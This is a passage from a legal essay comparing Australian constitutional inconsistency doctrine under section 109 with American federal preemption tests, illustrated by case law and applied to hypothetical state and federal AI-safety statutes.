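| Weekly payments | Current wage for 26 weeks, then 90 percent of average earnings, with conditions | One formula for 45 weeks, then another, with a duty to undertake rehabilitation |
| Permanent injury | Up to $100,000, rising over time | Up to $80,000, and nothing unless the impairment is above 10 percent |
| Pain and suffering | Up to $50,000, rising over time | Two sums, each $15,000 times a percentage that reflects the worker's condition |
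| Interest | Yes | No |

All seven judges found a direct conflict, even though Telstra could presumably have paid Worthing the state amounts without breaking any Commonwealth law. The Commonwealth Act settled what an injured worker would receive and therefore what the employer would have to pay. A state claim would "qualify, impair and, in some respects, negate" that arrangement. The judges borrowed an earlier chief justice's phrase, "direct collision", for a state law that imposes a greater obligation than the federal law has provided for. The New South Wales law would have taken away Telstra's right to pay only the Commonwealth amount.

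The New South Wales Court of Appeal had made the same comparison and found "gross inconsistencies", yet it let Worthing's claim go ahead because it decided that the Commonwealth Act did not cover the field. One section of the Act stopped Commonwealth payments to a worker who had already recovered state compensation, and the appeal judges took this to mean that Parliament expected state claims to continue. The High Court said they did not need to ask whether the Act covered the field, since a direct conflict is enough to defeat a state law. It also read the section as meant only to stop workers from collecting twice when they had several employers under different schemes or had claims under foreign law.

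Worthing relied on *Union Steamship v King* (1988), in which a crew attendant on an interstate ship had won a very similar argument. The attendant could get nothing under the Commonwealth's compensation Act for seamen, because the injury had not reduced the attendant's capacity to earn full wages, but was entitled to compensation under New South Wales law. The High Court allowed the state claim. It found that the seamen's Act was written on the assumption that injured sailors had other remedies, and only prevented double recovery. Extra state compensation therefore conflicted with the Commonwealth Act covering the linesman but not with the seamen's Act, because the two Acts treated other sources of compensation differently. Parliament later repealed the seamen's Act, and its replacement expressly excludes state workers' compensation laws.

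### Conduct that Parliament left free

A state law can also conflict with a Commonwealth law by taking away a freedom that the Commonwealth law leaves. This is harder to see because a statute often leaves people free to do something by not prohibiting it. The leading case is the High Court of Australia's *Dickson v The Queen* (2010). Australian customs officers had stored a large quantity of cigarettes they had seized in a padlocked part of a private warehouse, and thieves cut the padlock and took them. A Victorian court convicted Kevin Dickson of conspiring to steal the cigarettes and sentenced him to five and a half years in prison. The prosecution relied only on Victorian law, and the judge told the jury to assume that the cigarettes belonged to the warehouse company.

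In Dickson v The Queen, the High Court held that the goods Dickson was convicted of conspiring to steal belonged to the Commonwealth, because customs still had possession of them. The Commonwealth had its own offence of conspiring to steal Commonwealth property, and it was narrower than Victoria's. The Commonwealth Criminal Code requires at least one conspirator to have done something to carry out the agreement, and a person who withdraws before that and takes reasonable steps to prevent the crime is not guilty. Victoria's offence had neither limit, so it could apply to someone who agreed to steal from customs but then withdrew and tried to stop the theft, even if that person was not guilty under Commonwealth law. Because of this conflict, the Court quashed Dickson's conviction.

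Dickson's group had obviously gone beyond agreeing to steal the cigarettes, since it had taken them. The Court compared the two offences instead of asking whether a jury would also have convicted him of the federal one, so it still found that the state law conflicted with the Commonwealth law.

Every statute leaves some conduct unregulated, so the states could add almost nothing if judges applied *Dickson* loosely and treated each gap as a protected freedom. But the gap in *Dickson* came from conditions that Parliament had written into the offence, so it was easy to see as deliberate. Dour and Taylor's *Manufactured Inconsistency* quotes an older remark of Dixon's about state laws that add duties or liberties to those "which the Federal law had decided to be sufficient". Lawyers for a state and for a company challenging its law will dispute whether Parliament considered the extra duty and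 rejected it or never thought about it.

A state law can also conflict directly with a Commonwealth law by overriding a decision that the Commonwealth law leaves to a company. In *Australian Mutual Provident Society v Goulden* (1986), a blind man complained under New South Wales anti-discrimination law after a life insurer refused him a policy benefit. The Commonwealth's Life Insurance Act let insurers classify risks on the advice of their actuaries, and the High Court held that the state law would override that judgment. If a national AI statute left developers to set their own safety thresholds, the same argument could be made against a state law that set the thresholds for them. The three American state laws also leave the thresholds to the developer.

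### Overlapping laws that survived

A year after *Dickson*, Vera Momcilovic made a similar argument and lost. A jury had convicted her of trafficking methylamphetamine under Victoria's Drugs Act. The offence had a maximum sentence of 15 years, compared with 10 for the equivalent Commonwealth offence. Federal juries must also be unanimous, while Victoria accepts some majority verdicts.

In the High Court of Australia's *Momcilovic v The Queen* (2011), Chief Justice Robert French found no conflict between the Victorian and Commonwealth drug laws. Victoria in substance punished conduct that was already a Commonwealth crime, so, unlike in *Dickson*, it had not prohibited anything that Parliament had left people free to do. Victoria was more lenient in one respect. Commonwealth law presumed that a person who possessed two grams meant to sell the drug, and the accused then had to disprove it. Victoria's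 threshold was six grams, and crossing it only gave the prosecution some evidence.

The higher maximum sentence was a better argument for Momcilovic. French answered it with a general Commonwealth rule that nobody whom a state has punished for an act can be punished again for the same act under Commonwealth law. The Commonwealth had in effect agreed to stand back when a state went first. Its drug offences also came with a section declaring that they could operate alongside state offences with different penalties, which French considered relevant but not decisive. Justice Kenneth Hayne disagreed, and thought that the different penalties did produce a conflict. (Momcilovic won a new trial on another ground. The trial judge had wrongly made her prove that she did not know about the drugs.)

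The High Court of Australia's *Jemena Asset Management (3) Pty Ltd & Ors v Coinvest Limited* (2011) involved something closer to the ordinary complaint of a regulated business. Australian employers owe long service leave, an extended period of paid leave, to long-serving employees. Construction workers often change employers, so Victoria set up a fund that pays them based on their total time in the industry. Every employer of construction workers had to register, supply details of those workers and pay a charge for each one. Several companies that ran electricity infrastructure already owed their workers long service leave under federal industrial agreements and awards. They sued after the fund's trustee pressed them for information.

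The companies lost at trial, on appeal and in the High Court. The federal instruments dealt with leave that a worker earned from a particular employer, and contained nothing about benefits that moved with the worker between jobs. The Victorian fund paid money but did not grant leave. After paying the state charge, each company still owed its workers the same leave as before.

This is hard to reconcile with *Telstra* if only the amounts matter, because both state laws made an employer pay more than the Commonwealth required. But the New South Wales Act would have replaced the Commonwealth's figure for the same injury with a different one, whereas the Victorian fund left the Commonwealth entitlement intact and added a different kind of benefit.

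### Significant and not trivial

A state law must also affect the Commonwealth law "significantly and not trivially", as Dour and Taylor put it, citing *Telstra* and *Jemena*. Without some threshold, section 109 would invalidate many harmless state laws, because almost any state rule takes time or money that a company could have spent complying with a Commonwealth one. The companies in *Jemena* had to complete forms and pay a levy. If that had been enough to create a conflict, a state could hardly tax or inspect an employer with a federal award.

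The threshold seems to concern the effect on the Commonwealth's rule, since the cost to the company does not explain the results. Worthing's claim produced a conflict although it involved one man's back injury, while the Victorian charge applied to every construction worker on the payroll and produced none. Dour and Taylor leave open how significant the effect must be, and the cases give no figure. The threshold mainly helps a state that imposes small administrative burdens. It would be less help to a state that shortened a deadline if the Commonwealth Parliament had a reason for choosing the longer one.

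### A minimum or a complete rule?

In most of these cases the judges had to decide whether the Commonwealth law set a minimum that a state could add to, or settled completely what people must and need not do. The seamen's Act and the long service leave instruments set minimums. The compensation Act in *Telstra* settled the amount of compensation, and the conspiracy offence in *Dickson* settled where criminal liability began. The answer can differ between duties in one statute, because section 109 invalidates a state law only to the extent of the inconsistency.

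Suppose the Commonwealth gave AI developers 15 days to report an incident and an Australian state gave them 72 hours. The *Daniell* test would find no conflict, because a developer could obey both laws by reporting within 72 hours. If Parliament meant 15 days only as the latest acceptable date, the state law would add to a minimum requirement. If Parliament meant developers to have that time to investigate, the state law would take away 12 of those days, and a developer could rely on *Telstra* and *Dickson*. A judge could not tell which Parliament meant from the deadline alone and would have to look at the rest of the statute. A section stating that developers need not report sooner would probably settle the question.

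### How far can a lawyer predict the answer?

High Court judges have usually agreed about the result, and were unanimous in *The Kakariki*, *Telstra*, *Dickson* and *Jemena*. Other judges and lawyers have found the test harder. In *Telstra*, four New South Wales judges, one at trial and three on appeal, let Worthing's claim proceed before the High Court stopped it. Only at the High Court hearing of his appeal did Dickson's lawyers raise the section 109 argument that freed him, and Momcilovic's lawyers had not raised theirs in the court below either.

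The High Court has become more willing to let state and Commonwealth penalties for the same conduct coexist. In *Ex parte McLean* (1930), a shearer faced punishment under both a federal award and a state statute for the same careless handling of sheep, and the Court held that the state statute could not apply to him. Momcilovic faced a state maximum sentence five years longer than the Commonwealth's, but only Justice Hayne thought this made the state law invalid. The outcomes differed partly because the Commonwealth had by then passed laws to accommodate the states.

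In *Ansett v Wardley* (1980), the judges split over what right a Commonwealth law had given. The airline Ansett had refused to hire Deborah Wardley as a pilot because she was a woman, and she relied on Victoria's anti-discrimination law. Ansett argued that a federal industrial agreement let it dismiss pilots on notice, and that the state law limited that right. All six judges applied much the same test to the same clause. Four read it as giving a right to dismiss within the ordinary law, which included the state's ban on discrimination, and two read it as giving a right that the state could not limit.

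The test is therefore fairly predictable when the laws flatly contradict each other, as in *McBain*, or when Parliament has fixed the amount that one person owes another. It is much less predictable when the Commonwealth law sets a duty and doesn't address anything further. Evatt thought in 1937 that no "rule of universal application" could identify inconsistency. Rumble (1980), in *The Nature of Inconsistency under Section 109 of the Constitution*, argued that the various tests are only guidelines and that there is one category of inconsistency. In a 2019 case about hot air balloons, Justice Stephen Gageler questioned whether separating direct from indirect inconsistency is useful, and said that the central question is always the intention of the particular Commonwealth law. If Gageler is right, a lawyer deciding whether a state can shorten a 15-day deadline has to ask how much of the subject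 Parliament meant to settle, which is the same question judges ask when deciding whether a Commonwealth law covers the field.

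## What does it mean for a Commonwealth law to cover the field?

A Commonwealth law covers the field when Parliament meant it to be the complete law on a subject. A state law on the same subject then gives way, even if everyone could obey both or the state copied the Commonwealth's rules word for word. The doctrine can therefore displace state laws that the tests for direct conflict would not.

A judge first has to identify the field, meaning the subject the Commonwealth law regulates, and decide whether Parliament meant the law to be complete on that subject. Both steps depend mainly on reading the Commonwealth law. The judge then asks whether the state law enters the field.

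Parliament sometimes states in an Act whether it intends the Act to cover the field. When it has not, judges look for an "implicit negative proposition", which means that the Commonwealth's rules are to be the only ones on the subject. The High Court of Australia's *Work Health Authority v Outback Ballooning Pty Ltd* (2019) lists several clues. A detailed scheme or a specific rule of conduct may suggest that Parliament meant to leave nothing for the states to add, while a provision that allows for other laws suggests the opposite. The Victorian Government Solicitor's Office adds that some subjects, such as the prevention of collisions at sea, seem to need a single set of rules.

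*Hume v Palmer* (1926) concerned the collision rules for ships. New South Wales had copied the Commonwealth's rules almost exactly, but with different penalties and different courts, and it fined a man under its own version. Murray-Jones's *The Tests for Inconsistency under Section 109 of the Constitution* (1979) shows that all four judges who ruled against the state thought the Commonwealth law covered the field. One of the four, Hayden Starke, wrote that a second set of penalties would have "disturbed or deranged" a uniform code.

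### A 44-hour week and a 48-hour week

The doctrine's first clear statement came in a dispute over nine shillings and fourpence in pay. John Cowburn belonged to an engineers' union and worked for Clyde Engineering in New South Wales. A Commonwealth tribunal's December 1924 award for his industry set ordinary hours at 48 a week and let employers deduct pay for time missed. New South Wales then passed the Forty-four Hours Week Act 1925, which cut the ordinary week to 44 hours and entitled workers under federal awards to a full week's wage for those hours. Cowburn worked 44 hours in a week of January 1926, the company deducted four hours' pay, and he sued.

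A magistrate awarded him the money. In the High Court, lawyers on Cowburn's side argued that an employer could obey both laws, because the award only set a minimum wage and a maximum number of ordinary hours, so a company that paid more for fewer hours would break neither. Owen Dixon, the company's barrister and not yet a judge, replied that inconsistency was "a conflict between the wills of the two Legislatures".

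Dixon won by five votes to two in the High Court of Australia's *Clyde Engineering Company Limited v Cowburn* (1926). Two of the majority, Adrian Knox and Frank Gavan Duffy, held that a state law is inconsistent when it takes away a right that a Commonwealth law confers. Isaac Isaacs went further, writing that if a legislature with power over a subject shows "an intention to cover the whole field", that is conclusive of inconsistency when another legislature enters the same field "to any extent".

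Isaacs accepted that the New South Wales Act did not purport to amend the award and only created a separate right to more pay. He compared this to a Commonwealth judgment ordering B to pay A £500 for a wrong, followed by a state judgment ordering B to pay another £100 for the same wrong. The second judgment does not formally change the first, but B now owes £600 for a wrong that the first court had valued at £500.

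His larger concern was the Commonwealth's power to settle industrial disputes that cross state borders. If any state could add to an award, he wrote, it would be "a mere target to be pierced at any selected point". A state could also take benefits away from workers, so neither side could rely on a settlement. Henry Higgins and Charles Powers dissented, holding to the older view that two laws are consistent if a person can obey both.

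The idea predates Isaacs. Murray-Jones thinks the phrase probably came from American law, and finds it in the 1909 edition of a textbook on the Australian Constitution. Dixon cited *Houston v Moore*, an 1820 US Supreme Court case, in his argument for the company. Rumble points to a second source, the rule that a later Act replaces an earlier Act of the same parliament if the later one is meant to cover the whole subject. Isaacs used that reasoning to decide between Acts of different parliaments.

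Dixon restated the doctrine as a judge in *Ex parte McLean* (1930), where a federal award and a state statute both dealt with a shearer's conduct. A grazier had accused the shearer of neglecting his shearing contract, and according to the High Court of Australia, the award bound both men. Dixon asked whether Parliament meant to state "completely, exhaustively, or exclusively, what shall be the law governing the particular conduct". If Parliament meant only to add to state law, both laws apply.

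Dixon also gave an example of a state law that would survive. If the award forbade shearers to injure sheep, a shearer who maliciously wounded one would break the award, but the state could still prosecute him for the crime. The award concerned dealings between employers and workers, and the criminal law concerned cruelty or damage to animals. A field is therefore a subject of regulation, and two laws can apply to the same act without being in the same field.

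### How the description of the field decides the case

Two discrimination cases from the early 1980s show that the result can depend heavily on how a judge describes the subject. In *Ansett v Wardley* (1980), the airline that had refused to hire Deborah Wardley as a pilot relied on its federal industrial agreement. If the field was the employment of airline pilots, Victoria's Equal Opportunity Act had plainly entered it. But the majority treated the agreement as a settlement of industrial matters between an airline and its pilots. Victoria's Act prohibited sex discrimination generally, in schools and shops as well as workplaces. The agreement did not deal with that subject, so the state law survived.

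In *Viskauskas v Niland* (1983) Aboriginal people had complained under the New South Wales Anti-Discrimination Act about racial discrimination in the supply of goods and services. The state's Act was as general as Victoria's, but this time the Commonwealth had legislated on the same subject, in the Racial Discrimination Act 1975. That Act gave effect to an international convention, and the High Court held unanimously that Parliament meant it to be the complete law on racial discrimination in Australia. The state's prohibition was invalid. (Parliament soon amended its Act to make room for state laws.)

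Victoria's law survived alongside an industrial agreement that did not address sex discrimination, while a Commonwealth Act with the same aim as the New South Wales law displaced it. These results make more sense if the purpose of section 109 is to tell people which law applies to them than if it is to stop states from working against national policy. If both laws had applied in New South Wales, a hotel or shop there would have answered to two sets of officials and two procedures for one act of discrimination.

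A field also cannot be wider than the Commonwealth's power to legislate. In *Airlines of New South Wales v New South Wales (No 2)* (1965), an airline had Commonwealth permission to fly certain routes within the state but no state license for them. The High Court upheld the state's licensing law. Lane, a textbook writer, explained that the two licenses covered different subjects, as the Commonwealth license concerned safety and the state license concerned public need. Murray-Jones disagrees and says the state won because the Commonwealth lacked the power to regulate flights within a state exhaustively. On that reading, Parliament could not have covered the field even if it had clearly stated that it intended to.

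### A death at a balloon launch

On July 13, 2013, Outback Ballooning took passengers to a launch site some distance from Alice Springs airport, in the Northern Territory. In a short briefing, staff told them to avoid the motor-driven fan that inflates the balloon. The staff then started the fan, and three passengers climbed into the basket. As the fourth, Stephanie Bernoth, approached it, the fan sucked in her scarf and dragged her toward its metal guard. She later died of her injuries.

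The territory's Work Health Authority charged the company under a local statute that requires every business to protect people from risks created by its work "so far as is reasonably practicable". The authority alleged that the company could have warned passengers about loose clothing, put a barrier around the fan and kept people from walking past it. The maximum fine was $1.5 million. The company argued that air safety was a Commonwealth subject and that the local statute could not apply.

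Section 109 did not strictly govern the case, because it applies only to state laws and the Northern Territory is not a state. The territory's parliament exists under a Commonwealth Act, so its laws must still give way to Commonwealth laws. Both sides agreed that the judges could apply the section 109 cases by analogy.

The lower courts disagreed. A magistrate dismissed the charge on November 6, 2015, ruling that Commonwealth legislation covered "all aspects of the safety of air operations", in the words of the High Court of Australia's outline of the appeal. In April 2017 a Supreme Court judge reversed that decision, describing the field more narrowly as safety in flight and anything on the ground that affects it. Three appeal judges restored the magistrate's ruling in October 2017, following *Heli-Aust v Cahill*, a 2011 Federal Court decision on the same aviation law. In February 2019 six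 of the seven High Court judges let the prosecution go ahead.

The company had described the field as the setting and enforcement of safety standards in air navigation or air operations, and both sides accepted that air operations include boarding. In joint reasons, five of the judges found that Parliament had not meant the aviation law to be complete on such a broad subject.

They observed that aircraft operators already had to obey many other laws. The company conceded that a grossly careless operator could face a manslaughter charge, and other statutes dealt with compensation for dead and injured passengers. In 2011 the Commonwealth had passed its own workplace-safety Act, with the same duty as the territory's. That Act applied to public authorities and expressly counted an aircraft as a workplace. Parliament would hardly have imposed this duty if it thought aviation law excluded such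 duties.

The aviation law also contained no specific rule about what happened to Bernoth. It required operators in general terms to take reasonable care and not to be reckless. The Civil Aviation Safety Authority, the national regulator, could have given directions about how passengers board, but had not. The company's operations manual did tell staff to keep passengers well clear of a running fan, but a company manual is not a Commonwealth law. In *McLean*, by contrast, the award had imposed the same duty whose breach the state was punishing.

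According to the joint judgment, one subsection put the matter "beyond doubt". It provides that the section of the Civil Aviation Act imposing the duty of reasonable care "does not affect any duty imposed by, or under, any other law". The judges concluded that Parliament had designed the Act to work alongside other laws, including the territory's statute.

The five judges also relied on a provision that preserves territory laws that can operate alongside the aviation regulations. A state could not use that provision, which mentions only territories, but the result in a state would probably be the same because the judges treated the duty-of-care subsection as decisive.

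Justice Gageler agreed with the result but thought the Commonwealth had covered a much larger field, the setting and enforcement of standards for the safe operation of aircraft. The regulations set a minimum height of 500 feet over open country. He reasoned that a state rule requiring 700 feet would be invalid, even though a pilot could obey both laws by flying at 700, because Parliament wanted the same height everywhere. A general duty to take reasonable care was different because the subsection had left that duty to other laws. He compared this to driving, where people must obey the road rules and also take reasonable care, without any conflict between the two duties.

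Justice James Edelman dissented, starting from the treaties on which Australian aviation law rests, beginning with the Paris Convention of 1919 and its successor, the Chicago Convention of 1944. Countries joined them to secure uniform rules, and a country that departs from an international standard must notify the others. Edelman reasoned that everyone involved in a flight needs to know which rules apply and whose directions to follow, which becomes difficult with two regulators even if their rules are identical. Under the territory's statute, workplace inspectors could enter an aircraft without notice and seize it.

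He defined the field as standards of safety in air navigation. He thought it could not sensibly be limited to the time after take-off, because the law governing a careless act would then change as the balloon left the ground. The field therefore included boarding next to a running fan. The territory's statute covered businesses in general, but when the business is flying, he said, workplace safety and air safety become the same subject. Negligence lawsuits could continue because they protect an injured person's rights and do not regulate safety as such. So could the ordinary criminal law, which also has a different purpose.

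Edelman also had a good answer to the subsection. Parliament added it in 1995, when, in his view, the aviation law had long covered the field, so words stating that a new section "does not affect" other duties could not bring back duties the older law had already excluded. He accused the other side of assuming what it had to prove. The joint judgment criticised the company's argument for the same reason, saying it started by assuming that the rest of the Act was exclusive. Each side read the ambiguous subsection according to what it already thought about whether the Act covered the field.

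The company may have lost partly because it claimed such a broad field. The joint judgment noted that the company had not claimed a narrower one, such as a particular part of the boarding process, and that nobody disputed that the Commonwealth had covered some of those parts. For instance, a Commonwealth order forbids refueling while passengers are boarding, and a local rule on that point would be much more vulnerable. After the ruling, SBS's *Balloon firm can be prosecuted over death* reported that the authority would restart the prosecution.

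### Is the field only a metaphor?

Counting the three judges in *Heli-Aust*, eight judges had by then held that the aviation law shut out a local workplace-safety charge and seven had held that it did not, though all were reading the same legislation. The High Court split evenly in *O'Sullivan v Noarlunga Meat* (1955) on whether a South Australian law regulating all slaughtering could stand alongside Commonwealth regulation of slaughter for export. The Chief Justice's casting vote decided the case against the state.

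Critics blame the word "field", because the subject of a statute can be described broadly or narrowly and the metaphor doesn't help a judge choose. The field in the balloon case could have been aviation, air safety, passenger safety on the ground or inflation fans. Similarly, the field of a statute requiring AI developers to publish safety frameworks might be corporate disclosure, catastrophic risk or AI development as a whole. A state rule protecting whistleblowers would fall inside some of those fields and outside others.

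Murray-Jones made this criticism in the *Federal Law Review*. He called the word "very imprecise" and doubted that anyone could say what separates a law that covers a field from one that settles a specific point. He found that three leading textbook writers counted two, three and four tests of inconsistency, fifty years after the High Court had supposedly settled the matter. He suggested that a "field" could be a very small area of regulation, in which case the doctrine would include nearly every case except those in which nobody can obey both laws. He wanted judges to state more clearly which factors had influenced their decisions.

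His main example was *McLean*. He read Dixon as finding the award too narrow to cover a field and the other judges as finding it wide enough, so that even the founders of the doctrine could not agree on what a field was. Rumble replied in the same journal in 1980 that this was a basic misunderstanding. He argued that Dixon did find that the state had entered a field, namely the industrial relations that the Commonwealth had taken over for people bound by the award. The joint judgment in *Outback Ballooning* supports Rumble on this, because it explains *McLean* on the basis that Parliament had given awards exclusive authority over relations between the employer and the worker. But the two specialists' complete disagreement about the field in the doctrine's leading case supports Murray-Jones's wider point.

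Some judges have also objected to the phrase. Justice William Gummow avoided it in *Momcilovic* (2011) because, as Dour and Taylor quote him, it serves "only to confuse what is a matter of statutory interpretation". He noted that Dixon's classic formulations do not contain it. In *Outback Ballooning* the joint judgment suggested that "cover the subject matter" was perhaps more accurate. That wording avoids the metaphor, but a judge still has to decide how broadly to state the subject matter.

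Justice Gageler gave the fullest defense of the doctrine. He argued that the elected Parliament decides how far its law should reach, and that a judge's job is to find that decision in the law's words, context and purpose, not to choose the field. He also argued that a group that deliberates under settled procedures can have intentions distinct from what each member privately wanted, and that legislatures are the best example. This was his answer to the doubt some lawyers have that several hundred politicians can intend anything as a body. He warned that a court that treats "intention" as a name for its own choice loses sight of its proper relationship with Parliament.

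He also thought that judges often take the steps in the wrong order. They should work out how much of the subject the Commonwealth law was meant to settle before they ask whether the state law interferes with it. A judge who starts with the state law is likely to define the field to include or exclude that law depending on how sensible it seems.

This is a good account of what judges ought to do, and Parliament can correct them, as it did after *Viskauskas*. It is less convincing as an account of how they reach their answers when Parliament has given no sign of what it intended. The members who voted for the Civil Aviation Act in 1988 probably never thought about a territory inspector and a balloon's inflation fan, so a judge who asks what they intended has to construct an answer from the Act's purpose. Gageler and Edelman both found a broad exclusive field in that purpose. The five other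 judges read the same provisions and found an Act designed to operate alongside other laws.

Gageler quoted an earlier judgment accepting that people who consider legislative intention a fiction can see the court as specifying the law's purpose. He and Edelman agreed almost entirely about the scope of the field, but disagreed about the outcome because of a single subsection.

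## How do the American preemption tests differ from the Australian ones?

American judges also start from the national statute but use different labels for what they find. Express preemption applies when a clause in the federal statute bars certain state laws. If there is no such clause, or it does not cover the state law in question, a court can still find implied preemption. Field preemption applies when federal regulation leaves no room for state law on a subject. Conflict preemption applies when nobody can obey both laws (impossibility) or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do (obstacle).

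Murray-Jones suggested in 1979 that the American impossibility test was similar to the Australian test of direct inconsistency, and that field and obstacle preemption together amounted to covering the field. The American cases only partly support him.

### Field preemption

In *Rice v Santa Fe Elevator* (1947), customers of Chicago grain warehouses complained to Illinois regulators about rates and practices, and the owners replied that they held federal licenses. Justice William Douglas described two ways Congress can exclude state regulation. Its scheme may be "so pervasive" that a court can reasonably infer that it left nothing for the states to add, or the federal interest in the subject may be "so dominant" that courts will assume federal law excludes state law on it.

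Lawyers cite *Rice* as the leading case on inferring a field, but the Court had to infer little because Congress had amended the warehouse statute in 1931 to make federal authority over licensed warehouses "exclusive". The 1916 version had deferred to state law. The Court barred Illinois from regulating any matter that the federal Act regulated, even where the federal rule was looser, and left the remaining matters to the state.

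In *Arizona v United States* (2012), Arizona had made it a state crime for a noncitizen to fail to complete or carry the registration papers that federal law already required. It argued that it was only helping to enforce the federal standard. Six of the eight justices who heard the case rejected this. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that in a field Congress occupies, "even complementary state regulation is impermissible". He also noted that Arizona had ruled out probation, which federal law allowed. New South Wales lost *Hume v Palmer*, the case about collision rules for ships, in almost the same way.

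A third American case involved duties closer to those in the state frontier laws. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil in Alaska in 1989, Washington State made its own rules for tankers, including rules on crew training, English skills and accident reporting. In *United States v Locke* (2000), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down several of them, including the reporting rule. Federal regulations already required ships to report accidents to the Coast Guard, and the Court held that Congress meant those regulations to be the only source of reporting duties on the matters they covered. An AI developer could cite *Locke* against a state's incident-reporting deadline. The state would answer that Congress has regulated shipping since 1789 but has barely begun to regulate AI.

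### Impossibility

California banned the sale of avocados that contained less than 8 percent oil. Federal rules based the ripeness of Florida avocados on picking date, weight and size, so some fruit that met the federal standard could not be sold in California. In *Florida Lime & Avocado Growers v Paul* (1963), the Supreme Court rejected the growers' preemption claim by five votes to four. The growers could obey both laws by leaving the fruit on the tree until it had enough oil, and the majority read the federal standard as only a minimum.

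*PLIVA v Mensing* (2011) made impossibility easier to prove. Gladys Mensing developed a severe movement disorder after taking a generic stomach drug, and sued the manufacturers under Minnesota law for inadequate warnings. Federal law required a generic drug to carry the same label as the brand-name product. The manufacturers could have asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to strengthen the label for everyone, but had not. The Court held by five votes to four that this did not matter, because the test was whether a company could "independently" do under federal law what state law required, and a company that needs an agency's permission cannot.

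Two years earlier, in *Wyeth v Levine*, the patient had kept her damages because she had taken a brand-name drug, whose manufacturer could strengthen the warning without waiting for the FDA. Whether a patient could recover damages therefore depended on whether the pharmacist had dispensed the brand or the generic. Justice Clarence Thomas, who wrote the *PLIVA* opinion, accepted that this distinction would make little sense to Mensing.

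An Australian judge would not have to stretch the idea of impossibility in this way. If federal law fixed the text of a label, a state duty to change it would "alter, impair or detract from" the federal law, whether or not the company could have asked for permission.

### Obstacle preemption

In 1939 Pennsylvania required adult foreigners to register every year, pay a dollar and carry an identity card. A year later Congress set up a national register that foreigners had to join once, with no duty to carry a card. A person could have obeyed both laws, but in *Hines v Davidowitz* (1941) the Supreme Court barred Pennsylvania from enforcing its law, by six votes to three, because it was an obstacle to "the full purposes and objectives of Congress". Justice Hugo Black listed terms that earlier judges had used for such conflicts, including "inconsistency" and "occupying the field", and said that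 none of them gave an infallible test. Justice Evatt had written much the same about section 109 in 1937.

*Geier v American Honda* (2000) extended the obstacle test to a company's choice of product design. Alexis Geier was injured when her 1987 Honda Accord hit a tree. The car had seat belts but no airbag, and she argued that the law of the District of Columbia required one. Federal regulators had required manufacturers to fit only some of their 1987 cars with airbags or other automatic restraints. They explained that they wanted a mix of devices, introduced gradually, partly because they feared a public backlash. Five justices held that a duty to fit an airbag in every such car would have defeated that plan.

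The statute in *Geier* also had a savings clause, a provision that keeps named kinds of state law in operation. It provided that compliance with a federal safety standard did not exempt anyone from liability "under common law", the law that judges make in deciding cases such as Geier's. The majority read the clause as protecting such lawsuits from the statute's express preemption clause, but held that an ordinary conflict with federal law could still defeat them. The four dissenters thought Congress had already answered the question in Geier's favor.

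The justices limited *Geier* in *Williamson v Mazda* (2011). A passenger had died in a minivan seat that had only a lap belt, and federal rules let manufacturers choose between that and a lap-and-shoulder belt. The Court let the lawsuit proceed because regulators had allowed the lap belt for its lower cost and did not particularly want to preserve the choice. A company that relies on a federal option therefore has to show that regulators had a reason for keeping it open.

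The manufacturer in *Wyeth v Levine* could not show anything like this. Diana Levine, a musician, lost part of her arm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug went wrong. The company argued that the FDA had struck the right balance when it approved the label, but six justices disagreed. Congress knew that patients had been suing drug companies under state law for some seventy years and had never stopped them, although it had written a preemption clause for medical devices. The majority concluded that Congress saw the lawsuits as an additional protection for patients.

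*Geier* and *Wyeth* differ in the same way as the Australian cases on compensation and long service leave. Federal regulators in *Geier* had decided how much to require of manufacturers and had reasons for not requiring more, while the drug label in *Wyeth* was a minimum that a company could improve on.

### Reading an express clause

When Congress writes a preemption clause, the argument is mostly about its wording. The Supreme Court decided several such cases in the term that ended in summer 2026. Farnsworth (2026) counts at least eight of that term's 67 opinions as directly affecting federalism.

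The largest was the Supreme Court's *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026). John Durnell had used the weedkiller Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a cancer of the blood. A Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million because the label had not warned him. Federal pesticide law bars states from imposing labeling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which approves each label, had repeatedly concluded that the weedkiller's active ingredient was unlikely to cause cancer.

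Both sides agreed that a jury verdict of this kind counts as a state requirement, but they disagreed about what the federal requirement was. Durnell argued that federal law required adequate warnings, as Missouri law does, so the two requirements were the same. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for seven justices, said that this put the federal duty at "far too high a level of generality". Once the EPA has approved a label, the manufacturer must use it, and Missouri was demanding a different one.

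Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented with Justice Gorsuch. She read the clause as leaving room for state duties that run parallel to federal ones, as the Court had held in *Bates v Dow Agrosciences* (2005), another pesticide case. She did not consider the EPA's approval of a label to be a labeling requirement in itself. The majority did not dispute that equivalent state duties survive, so the outcome depended on how broadly each side described the federal rule. Australian judges have the same difficulty in deciding how broadly to describe the field a federal law covers.

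The clause in *Monsanto* also shows that an express clause can preempt less state law than an occupied field would. It covers only labels and packaging, and it lets a state keep a labeling duty that matches the federal one. The majority pointed out that a state could still ban the pesticide altogether.

American courts read savings clauses just as literally. In *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC* (2026), Shawn Montgomery had lost a leg when a truck hit his parked tractor-trailer. He sued the broker that had arranged the truck's shipment, alleging that it had hired a trucking company with a poor safety rating. Federal law displaces state laws related to the prices, routes and services of truckers and brokers, but it preserves state safety authority "with respect to motor vehicles". All nine Supreme Court justices held that choosing a safe carrier concerns motor vehicles, so the lawsuit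 could go ahead.

The broker pointed out that a neighboring subsection, which covers shipments within one state, preempts state regulation of brokers and has no safety exception. The broker argued that Congress had little reason to protect brokers more fully there. Justice Amy Coney Barrett granted that the reason was not obvious, but answered that it was better "to live with the mystery than to rewrite the statute."

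This method works best when Congress uses wording that courts have already interpreted. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and to spare laws of "general applicability". Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* objects that both phrases come from other parts of constitutional law and have no settled meaning in preemption cases. Its example is a state law requiring employers to audit hiring software for racial or gender bias, which could be seen as generally applicable because of the discrimination ban behind it, or as a law about AI because of its text.

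### The presumption against preemption

*Rice* is also the usual source for the presumption against preemption, the rule that most favors the states. Douglas wrote that courts start by assuming Congress did not mean to displace the states' "historic police powers", their general authority over health, safety and welfare, unless that was its "clear and manifest purpose". In *Wyeth* the majority relied on this presumption in ruling for a patient who sued under state law, although federal agencies had regulated drug labels for decades.

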